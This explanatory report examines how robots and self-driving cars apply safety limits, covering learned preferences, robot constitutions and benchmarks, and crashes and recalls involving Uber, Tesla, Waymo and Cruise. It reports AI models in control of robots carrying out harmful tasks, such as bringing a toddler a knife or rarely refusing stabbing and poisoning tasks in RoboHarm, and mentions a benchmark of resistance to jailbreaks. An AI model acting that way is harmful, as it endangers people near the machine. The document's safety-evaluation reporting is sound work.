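Lin and Brown model each person's score for a clip as a personal part minus a large penalty, the same for everyone, if the clip contains anything unsafe. Suppose a clip has 50 steps and each step is worth between −1 and 1 to a person. The personal scores of the best and worst clips then differ by at most 100 points, so if the penalty is more than 100, everyone prefers every safe clip to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on enough comparisons will also rank every safe clip above every unsafe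 one.

A developer who adds the learned score to the reward for a new task also adds the crowd's other preferences, and those of the largest group dominate. In one test, the majority wanted the robot to stand still and supplied ten times as many comparisons as the rest. The reward model ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it also favoured standing still, which would interfere with training a robot to run.

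Lin and Brown's solution is to learn a set of skills instead of a single score. A neural network infers each user's type from their comparisons, and training then produces a low-level policy, or skill, for each type. All these skills should be safe, since all the users wanted safety. For a new task, a second policy learns which skill to use at each moment, using only the task's reward. That reward has no safety term to trade off against the task, but every available skill should already avoid the danger.

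Across six simulated tasks, two versions of this skills method caused 2% and 3% as much harm as policies trained only on the task. They earned 92% and 93% of the reward of a method that knew the true safety rule. Adding the crowd's score to the task reward with equal weight earned 82% of that reward and caused 5% as much harm as the task-only policies. When one group supplied most of the data, the skills method's results hardly changed, but the results from adding the scores got clearly worse.

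Asking people about safety separately still worked best. A version trained on comparisons about safety alone caused 1% as much harm and earned slightly more than the method that was given the rule. Developers should therefore collect such judgments when they can. Mixed preferences are more useful when the data already exist.

Lin and Brown generated all the preferences by formula, so the crowd agreed perfectly about what was dangerous. When they flipped some of the answers at random, harm rose while the task reward hardly changed. A developer who watched only the reward would not notice the added harm. Real crowds can also agree on something unsafe. For example, most of Siebert and Wallis's students accepted a one-second gap at 150 km/h.

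### Rules in ordinary language

The third approach is to write the limits in words and have an AI model apply them. Google DeepMind calls such a list of rules a robot constitution. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes tests of these constitutions, including Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, on a set of questions called the ASIMOV benchmark. Each question gives a model an instruction and a situation, sometimes with an image. Researchers compare the model's verdicts on the instructions, made with and without a constitution, with people's verdicts.

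One of the paper's questions is how specific the rules should be. "Never hand a child a hot drink" is easy to apply but doesn't cover a hot pan. "Never harm a human" covers both, but the model has to work out what causes harm. The paper also tests automatic amendments to the rules. A constitution has a practical advantage over a learned cost function because anyone can read it, object to a line and change it without collecting new data.

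More recent versions of the benchmark test more than a model's verdicts. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model directing a robot refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure. In November 2026 Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests how well a model resists attempts to talk it out of its rules. Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.5% on this test, according to *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026).

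A high score of this kind shows that a model keeps to its rules under pressure, but not that it notices when a rule applies. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five recent Claude models through six everyday situations, first as written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models' written answers were nearly always safe. In control of the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so we shouldn't expect these failure rates in homes. But better wording of a rule about knives and toddlers wouldn't help a robot that hasn't recognised the toddler.

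Models may also carry out plainly dangerous instructions. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test called RoboHarm, in which researchers at Robocurve had three AI systems control real robot arms and gave them five hazardous tasks. The systems explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one system on one task. Models may also fail to act on their own written reasoning. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an agent that discussed the obstacles around it and then ignored them in its plans.

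Robots must also react at the right time. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model for directing robots can stop a humanoid when a person comes near and restart it once the area is clear. In a separate test, the model had to find key moments in videos, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. That is good enough for many chores, but a robot that stops pouring a second late can spill hot coffee. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and describes it as one layer of protection among several.

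### A firm limit in an uncertain place

Lindner argues that constraints are a particularly natural way to represent what people want, especially where safety is at stake. Passengers usually want to arrive as quickly as possible while the car drives safely, rather than have the car balance speed against safety. Most people can say that a particular manoeuvre was unacceptable, though few could say how many minutes of travel time avoiding a collision is worth. A constraint also carries over to new tasks without retuning. For example, a robot shouldn't hand a child hot coffee whether it is serving breakfast or clearing the table.

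The objection is that the position of a learned limit is uncertain, yet it is enforced as if it were exact. A small error in a learned preference reduces comfort only slightly. But when breaking a limit would earn more reward, training pushes the policy right up to it, so a limit in the wrong place leads directly to harm. In Safe RLHF's obstacle tests, for example, the policies stayed within the limit they had learned, but that limit was too loose.

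Lindner's argument about the form a safety preference should take is convincing, but it gives no reason to trust any particular learned limit. The obstacle tests show that such limits can be too strict or too loose. A sensible precaution is to let learning tighten a limit but never loosen one that has a better basis than people's judgments. A car could learn from people to stay further back in fog, but their judgments should never bring it closer than its reaction time and brakes allow.

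### What to check before enforcing a learned limit

The easiest check is to find where the cost function sets the limit. A developer can run it on a series of situations that differ only in the following gap, from 0.3 to 4 seconds, and note the gap at which the cost crosses zero. That gap should never be shorter than the physical minimum, and it should be longer on wet roads. If the function allows a one-second gap for a car with a 1.5-second reaction time, the developer can reject it without further tests.

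The developer should then test the function on dangerous situations that it didn't learn from, especially ones close to the limit, and count missed dangers separately from false alarms. Overall accuracy can be high even if the function misses many dangers, because most situations are safe. To be 95% confident that the function misses fewer than one danger in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 dangerous cases without a miss. Those cases must resemble the ones the robot will meet. When the danger involves knives and children, most cases would have to come from simulators or tests with dummies.

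A function that passes these tests can still fail once a policy has trained against it, because the policy may learn behaviour that the function wrongly accepts. When Li, Ruan and Geng trained their cost model only on stored judgments, the robots' costs were 22.7 against a limit of 20 and 37.5 against a limit of 35. Adding new judgments during training brought both costs within their limits. People therefore need to check what the finished policy does and measure the harm directly where they can, since even a correct count of unsafe trips gives little information about how bad they were.

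People's judgments also need checking. Several people should label the same cases, and the developer should find out why they disagree before averaging their answers. Where the function's output is uncertain, or a situation is unlike anything in its data, the robot should treat the action as forbidden if it has a safe alternative, such as stopping and asking. Developers can use a formula for following distance to show that everyone who gave feedback was wrong, but they have no such formula for how close a robot may come to a frightened child, so people who know children well and did not supply the original labels have to make the final check.

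## Where have trade-offs worn away safety margins?

Developers sometimes give up part of a safety margin to make a machine faster or more comfortable. A policy can learn such a trade-off from training data, engineers can write it into the software, or a driver can pick it from a menu. When something goes wrong, it helps to know which of these happened, because the remedy may be to retrain the policy, change a number in the software or remove the menu option. Some failures that look like trade-offs turn out to be errors.

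### Driving styles in a controlled test

In simulation, researchers can change a car's driving style and keep everything else the same. In *Drive As You Like*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to imitate human driving, then used reinforcement learning to make aggressive, conservative and comfortable versions that differ only in the final layer. A language model chooses the version based on what the passenger says, so "I am running late for work" selects the aggressive one.

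Fan and colleagues wrote the reward for each style themselves rather than deriving it from passengers' preferences. Each reward is a weighted sum of average speed, acceleration, following distance and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), with no separate term for collisions. They then checked each version's eight-second plans against 2,000 recorded traffic scenes.

| Version | Average speed | Average jerk | Scenes with a collision |
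|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.6 m/s | 2.66 m/s³ | 17 (0.85%) |
| Conservative | 9.6 m/s | 2.58 m/s³ | 18 (0.90%) |
| Comfortable | 11.0 m/s | 1.85 m/s³ | 22 (1.10%) |
| Aggressive | 12.5 m/s | 2.43 m/s³ | 24 (1.20%) |

All three styles had more collisions than the original, but the differences are small. If collisions were independent, two equally safe planners would differ by seven or more collisions more than a quarter of the time. The results also aren't crash rates for real roads, because the scenes add up to about four and a half hours of driving and the other cars in a recording can't brake or swerve to avoid the planned path.

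The conservative version drove the slowest and still did no better than the original, possibly because retraining can damage a planner's driving whatever the target style. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues rewarded a planner directly for low speed and gentle acceleration. Over 20 rounds of training, its average speed fell by about a fifth, but its score in the nuPlan driving simulator fell from 93 to 62 out of 100. A developer therefore can't assume a cautious style is safe without testing it for collisions.

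The *SafeDojo* test on real arms is a rough equivalent for robots. The policy trained without a safety cost hit the obstacle far more often than the one trained with it. But the test left safety out of training altogether, which is a more drastic change than asking a robot to work a little faster.

### Uber's one-second pause

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself with one employee behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

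| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause |
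| 0.2 | 41 mph | Ended the pause, sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently |
| 0 | 39 mph | Hit her |

For more than four seconds, Uber's system couldn't work out that the pedestrian was crossing the road, because it discarded its record of where she had been whenever it changed her classification. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, although the company's test drivers often met people doing so.

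The trade-off came in the last 1.2 seconds. The engineers defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second. During that time it could check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the driver could take over. It didn't alert the driver when the pause began. Uber told investigators that it added the pause because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

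If the danger remained after the pause, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

The limit on jerk probably mattered more than the pause. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the system detected the emergency. If it had braked immediately within the jerk limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, by a rough calculation that assumes the brakes respond at once. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and the same maximum braking of 7 m/s², the car would have hit her at about 23 mph, a speed that pedestrians are much more likely to survive.

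The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was also off, which removed a layer of protection, but the recorded reason was technical and unrelated to comfort. According to the final NTSB report, Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Early coverage did not clearly separate the two decisions. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary report, which said that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

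That layer might have saved the woman's life. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her path, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

Engineers set the pause and the braking limits, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car learned either from data. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in a system under development, because such systems make mistakes. It criticised Uber for combining the pause with a decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and for also turning off Volvo's system. These choices left the driver as the main safeguard.

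The driver was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the woman or hit her at a lower speed. Uber had also weakened this safeguard about five months earlier, when it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one so that it could run more cars.

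Uber's concern about false alarms was still legitimate, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

After the crash, Uber shortened the pause in stages, testing the effect as it went, and then removed it. The company reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. This suggests the pause may have been unnecessary, but the comparison isn't fair, because Uber had also improved the software in other ways and was now testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

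### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's Full Self-Driving system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it at all times. In October 2020, Tesla added a feature that let the car pass through some junctions with stop signs without stopping fully. Tesla described how the feature worked in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it submitted to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

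The driver had to enable the rolling-stop feature in the settings. It worked only at junctions where every road had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph with a clear enough view, and the system had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition wasn't met, the car stopped completely.

Engineers wrote the rolling-stop rule and drivers switched it on, so it is not an example of a car learning bad habits from people. Its conditions were fairly cautious, and many human drivers do much the same at an empty junction. But the rule relied on the system to detect everyone nearby. A full stop matters most when the system has missed someone, because it gives a cyclist hidden behind a parked van another second or two to come into view.

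Tesla met with the regulator twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable the feature. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla said it knew of no collisions or injuries related to the feature, so the recall was based on an increased risk of collision. The lack of known collisions is weaker evidence of safety than the number of cars suggests, because Tesla first released the feature to a small early-access group.

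A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a second recall, of 362,758 Teslas, because the system could behave unsafely at junctions, for example by failing to stop completely or by driving straight on from a turn-only lane. It also didn't always follow speed limits. These faults may have been unintended, so this recall doesn't by itself show another trade-off.

### Speed as a menu choice

Tesla drivers can choose how assertively *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* drives. The manual lists five speed profiles. Sloth stays below the speed limit, Chill keeps to slower lanes, and Standard matches the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max drives faster still and changes lanes even more often.

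In October 2025, Tesla changed how drivers control the car's speed. According to the release notes quoted in TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named 'Sloth'* (2025), the system now chooses a speed based on the driver's profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic. More assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. Previously, drivers could choose how far above the limit the car could go. A writer for Electrek (2026) liked setting that margin to a specific figure, such as 10 km/h, and objects that the profiles don't give the same control.

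The old setting let drivers break the speed limit, but it was also a constraint they could understand, because someone who chose zero knew the car was supposed to stay within the limit. A profile combines speed with how readily the car changes lanes, and Tesla decides how fast each profile may go. A driver who finds Sloth too slow can't choose a more assertive profile and still hold the car to the speed limit.

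*Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* (Larry's World) describes an informal test in which only the Sloth profile stayed within the speed limit. Chill exceeded it by a couple of miles per hour and Standard by 5 to 10. A driver can therefore end up speeding without choosing the most aggressive profile, though one person's drives can't establish how the whole fleet behaves, especially when the software changes often.

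Even a small increase in speed can use up a lot of a car's safety margin. Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². From 50 km/h it stops in 19 metres, but from 60 km/h it is still moving at about 37 km/h after the same distance. On a five-kilometre trip at a steady speed, the extra 10 km/h saves one minute.

There is a reasonable argument for some of this speeding, but only when there is other traffic. The Electrek writer points out that nobody wants a car to drive at exactly 50 when the traffic around it is doing 60. A slower car may encourage others to overtake or follow too closely. Keeping up with traffic does not, however, protect a pedestrian who steps into the road.

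Drivers choose the profile, and Tesla decides what each one allows. In its descriptions, Tesla doesn't explain whether the speeds within a profile come from written rules or from training on human driving. Tesla has made the most cautious profile the default, but the car saves whichever profile the driver selects next.

A driver using Autopilot remains responsible for the car's speed. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* reports that police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla for travelling at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed Autopilot, and the police replied that driver-assistance technology does not replace the driver.

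### Violations that may be errors

Tests in Belgium suggest that a self-driving car may speed because it has the wrong speed limit, and not only because it prefers to go faster. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, reports that a road-safety group found the system speeding in most of the 30 km/h zones it tested around Brussels. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, adds that the car averaged 44 km/h in 55% of the zones and displayed the wrong speed limit in 90% of them, sometimes moments after correctly identifying a 30 km/h sign.

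A car that wrongly detects a 50 km/h limit may still be following the limit it detected. The system also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it, and the supervising driver sometimes had to intervene. The testers concluded that it did not recognise the rules for those streets. These failures are dangerous, but on this evidence they happened because the system misidentified the rules that applied.

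The US investigation of traffic violations by Teslas raises the same question. NHTSA opened it on 7 October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The agency had identified 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 reported injuries and no deaths. In most of the incidents, the car ran a red light or entered a lane for oncoming traffic.

In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car appeared to have stopped completely before driving on. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Both details are more consistent with the car failing to read the signals than with it running them to save time, although neither is proof. Investigators are also examining whether the car warns drivers of what it is about to do and gives them enough time to intervene.

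Tesla released its new speed profiles at about the same time as NHTSA opened its investigation, so they can't explain the incidents the agency had already collected. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (December 2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for crash logs, test results and details of its warnings. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Its list of alleged violations included red lights, wrong-way driving, misuse of lanes and railway crossings, but not speeding.

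The investigation was still open in March 2026, when Electrek described it as one of three concurrent federal investigations of the system. It began as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and opening one doesn't establish that a defect exists. The evidence published so far also doesn't show that the cars learned to run red lights to travel faster.

A more recent case does concern speeding, but it is only an allegation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The agency received the petition on 23 September 2026 and opened a review of about 1,000 vehicles on 9 October. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the agency lists no crashes or injuries.

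According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), the agency had not yet decided whether to grant the request for a full investigation, and Tesla did not immediately comment. Even if the videos show speeding, investigators would still need to find out why. The cars might have missed a sign, used the wrong hours for the school zone, or followed a setting that allows them to exceed the limit.

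### The case for assertive driving

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Waymo had also made its robotaxis more assertive. Waymo argues, with some reason, that timid driving can be dangerous too. A car that hesitates at a junction may confuse other drivers, and one that brakes whenever someone might pull out may be hit from behind.

The crash figures are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. Waymo has improved least on human drivers in rear-end crashes, and such crashes made up most of the incidents involving Uber's test cars. But cars waiting at red lights also get hit from behind, and the totals don't show how often hesitation was to blame.

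Some assertive driving doesn't reduce safety margins. A car that sets off promptly when the light turns green and the junction is clear saves time without getting closer to anyone. Cutting the following gap from 2.5 seconds to 1.2 also saves time, but it reduces the safety margin, and if the minimum gap is 1.5 seconds, the car is now below it. Passengers might describe both changes as more confident driving, so a developer has to measure gaps, braking and near misses before and after each change to tell them apart.

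It is unclear whether Waymo's engineers adjusted settings or retrained the driving policy. Waymo's published crash record doesn't settle whether the change made the cars safer either, because it combines many versions of the software. (A later section covers the company's school-bus violations.)

### Benefits on every trip, losses on a few

Speed and comfort affect every trip, while a lost safety margin usually matters only when something else goes wrong. Suppose a test car brakes hard for no reason once every 100 hours and meets a real emergency once every 10,000 hours. Its engineers receive 100 complaints about needless braking for every real emergency. Adding a pause before braking that prevents 90 of those needless stops would look like a great success until the emergency, when the pause would also delay necessary braking.

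The Tempe crash fits this pattern best, because Uber cited false alarms as its reason for the pause. The test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash. The driving-style study has a similar imbalance. The aggressive version's higher speed shows up in its average over all 2,000 scenes, while its collision count differs from the original's by only seven.

It is less certain that trade-offs have worn away safety margins in Tesla's case. Rolling stops and faster driving profiles save time on ordinary trips, but no crashes caused by rolling stops were found in the recall, and Tesla has the data to compare crash rates between profiles. The red-light incidents and the Belgian tests may not involve a trade-off.

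Uber and Tesla also relied on a human driver to provide the safety margin their systems lacked. The driver becomes a weaker safeguard as the system improves. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so a driver who has watched a car handle the same road dozens of times is less likely to be ready when it fails. The driver in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

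Developers can tell whether a trade-off is reducing safety margins without waiting for a crash. On ordinary trips, a car can record every second it spends below its minimum following gap, and how much harder it would have had to brake if the car in front had stopped. These measurements can reveal a shrinking margin even while passengers report that the ride has improved.

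## How do fixed rules fail in practice?

A car with a fixed minimum following gap won't shorten it to save time. But the rule works only if the car recognises the vehicle in front, and the rule doesn't cover every reason that vehicle might have slowed down. Robotaxis have run into both problems on public roads, and they have also broken one rule to keep another.

### The school bus in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a stationary school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. A developer would naturally make this a hard constraint, but the car still has to work out whether the signals are active.

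On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo stopped first, and three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver went past, the worker replied "No", and the Waymo passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The driver behind did the same, and there was no collision.

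The car stopped and asked for help, as a cautious designer would want, and nothing in this account suggests that it traded safety for time. The rule failed because the car accepted a wrong answer about whether the rule applied. The NTSB is still investigating and hasn't explained why the worker answered "No".

Whether a car follows a firm rule shouldn't depend on one remote worker's answer. Suppose the car's cameras make it 90% sure that a school bus's signals are on, which is odds of 9 to 1, and remote workers are wrong 2% of the time. If the car asks a worker whether the signals are on, a "No" is 49 times as likely when they are off as when they are on. That answer cuts the odds to about 1 to 5, which leaves a 16% chance that the signals are on. Waiting for the bus to leave might take a minute or two, so the car should pass only if its own cameras also show that the lights are off and the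 stop arms are in.

### What the recall fixed

Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier, for a different reason. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around the bus. The agency asked Waymo when its cars or remote workers may decide to pass a stopped school bus.

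According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road. In those cases, the rule against obstructing buses overrode the rule to stop for them, which protects children.

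The remedy changed the priority so that staying stopped for the bus comes before getting out of a vehicle's way. Waymo installed it on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to file a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. When it announced the recall, Waymo said it believed its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas officials to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

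CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin school district recorded five more violations in November and another on 1 December. By late January the district had documented 23 since the start of the school year, according to Education Week (2026). The recall's main change wouldn't have prevented the incident on 12 January, because that car drove on after a person gave it a wrong answer.

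On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's fix for school-bus violations had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

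The agency's finding shows that the fix didn't end the problem, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the fix is much longer. If Waymo's cars had illegally passed 10 buses a month for those two months and 3 a month for the next nine months of school, the fix would have cut the rate by 70%, yet most of the incidents (27 of 47) would have come after it. NHTSA hasn't published the total, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

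Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because a citation requires someone to catch the car and schools have been closed for part of the period since March. The safety engineer Phil Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses.

Early in 2026, Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's cars commit school-bus violations perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. He doesn't show the calculation. Human drivers commit these violations too, as five did when they passed the bus on 12 January. Koopman also asks when a company should take its cars off the road after it learns that they are breaking a traffic law.

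The Austin school district asked Waymo only to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). A pause that short would have given up little of the safety benefit of Waymo's cars, which injure far fewer people than human drivers do. That benefit is a good argument against suspending the whole fleet over a rare violation, since doing so could cause more harm than it prevents.

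### Pulling over with someone under the car

A usually sensible rule, such as pulling over after a crash, can also make a car do terrible harm. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked but ran her over and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

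Cruise had programmed its cars either to stay where they were after a collision or to move out of traffic, depending on the case. Moving is often right, because a car stopped in a lane after a minor bump may cause another crash.

The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash as part of an outside review for Cruise, found that the car had misclassified it as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car had also lost track of the pedestrian. Her legs were visible to one of its cameras, but the software did not identify them as part of a person or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

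Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. The car pulled over because it had misclassified the collision. But the rule was also poorly designed. It let the car move without first checking that nobody was underneath, and a person could end up under a car after a real side impact too.

The school-bus rule had a similar weakness. In both cases the stationary car moved off because it recognised no sign of danger. A safer rule would keep the car stationary until it had positive evidence that moving was safe. The car would then wait needlessly more often, and waiting on a fast road can also be dangerous.

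### Closed lanes, floods and police officers

Human drivers deal with many situations their driving lessons never covered. A developer who relies on written rules has to anticipate these situations, or at least give the car a safe response to unfamiliar ones. Waymo's recalls in 2026 show how hard this is, even for a company with hundreds of millions of miles of experience.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, but only slowed down and carried on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars with this software might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix.

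The same month, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and entered freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to cars failing to recognise a construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo improved how its cars recognise construction zones, gave the zones more priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down whenever they might be in one. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

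The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

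Rolling roadblocks show why it is so hard to write a complete list of rules. In a rolling roadblock, a police car drives slowly across several lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. A self-driving car with no rule for roadblocks could classify the police car as an ordinary slow vehicle, which drivers may normally overtake. It might then keep a safe following gap, signal correctly, check the lane beside it and overtake the police car, which is what the officer is trying to prevent.

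Waymo's other November recall concerned cars that sometimes failed to stay stopped when a police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled them to. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the usual rules and follow instructions. A rule about traffic lights therefore needs another rule about who can overrule the lights, and the car must be able to tell a police officer's signal from a pedestrian's wave.

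Rivers reports that the two recalls apparently cover Waymo's whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. When Waymo filed the recalls, it had already corrected how the cars respond to hand signals but was still working on how they handle closed lanes. Its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

That restriction is also a fixed rule, but a much easier one to follow. A car can identify a freeway from a map alone, whereas it may have to interpret cones, signs, arrows and workers to determine whether a lane is closed. Limiting where a car drives is therefore a good response when its rules turn out to be incomplete. While the restriction lasts, the company loses some business, some trips take longer, and the car learns nothing about freeways unless the company tests it there with a human driver.

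### The danger of standing still

Stopping would have prevented several of these failures, but it can be deadly on a road where nobody expects it. In October 2025, two Tesla drivers died after their cars stopped in freeway lanes. The role of Tesla's driver-assistance software became public only in August 2026, when the news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA.

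*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes both cases. On the evening of 6 October, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the 43-year-old driver. Just after 3 am on 31 October, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup truck ran into the back of it.

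*A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's filing on the Arizona crash gives the car's speed as 0 mph and describes the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". The filing mentions clear weather and no unusual road conditions. The Florida filing also records a stationary car with the system engaged.

Nobody has publicly established why either car stopped. Tesla redacted its description of the crashes and the software version, so the filings don't show which of its driver-assistance systems was in use. The reporting rule applies whenever such a system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact, so the filings don't prove that the software stopped the cars.

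The software may have misread the road and braked for an obstacle that wasn't there. Or the cars may have been following a safety rule, since some driver-assistance systems are designed to slow the car to a halt when the driver stops responding. A mechanical fault or the driver's own braking could also explain a stop. Tesla holds data that could help show why the cars stopped, but until an investigator publishes it, these deaths are not evidence that a cautious rule killed anyone.

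A car that is stationary on a fast road is at risk of being hit from behind. A pickup travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph) covers 43 metres during a 1.5-second reaction time and another 60 while braking at 7 m/s². Its driver has to realise from more than 100 metres away, in the dark, that the lights ahead aren't moving. Under responsibility-sensitive safety, the following driver would be responsible for stopping in time, but that doesn't protect the person in the stationary car if the driver fails to do so.

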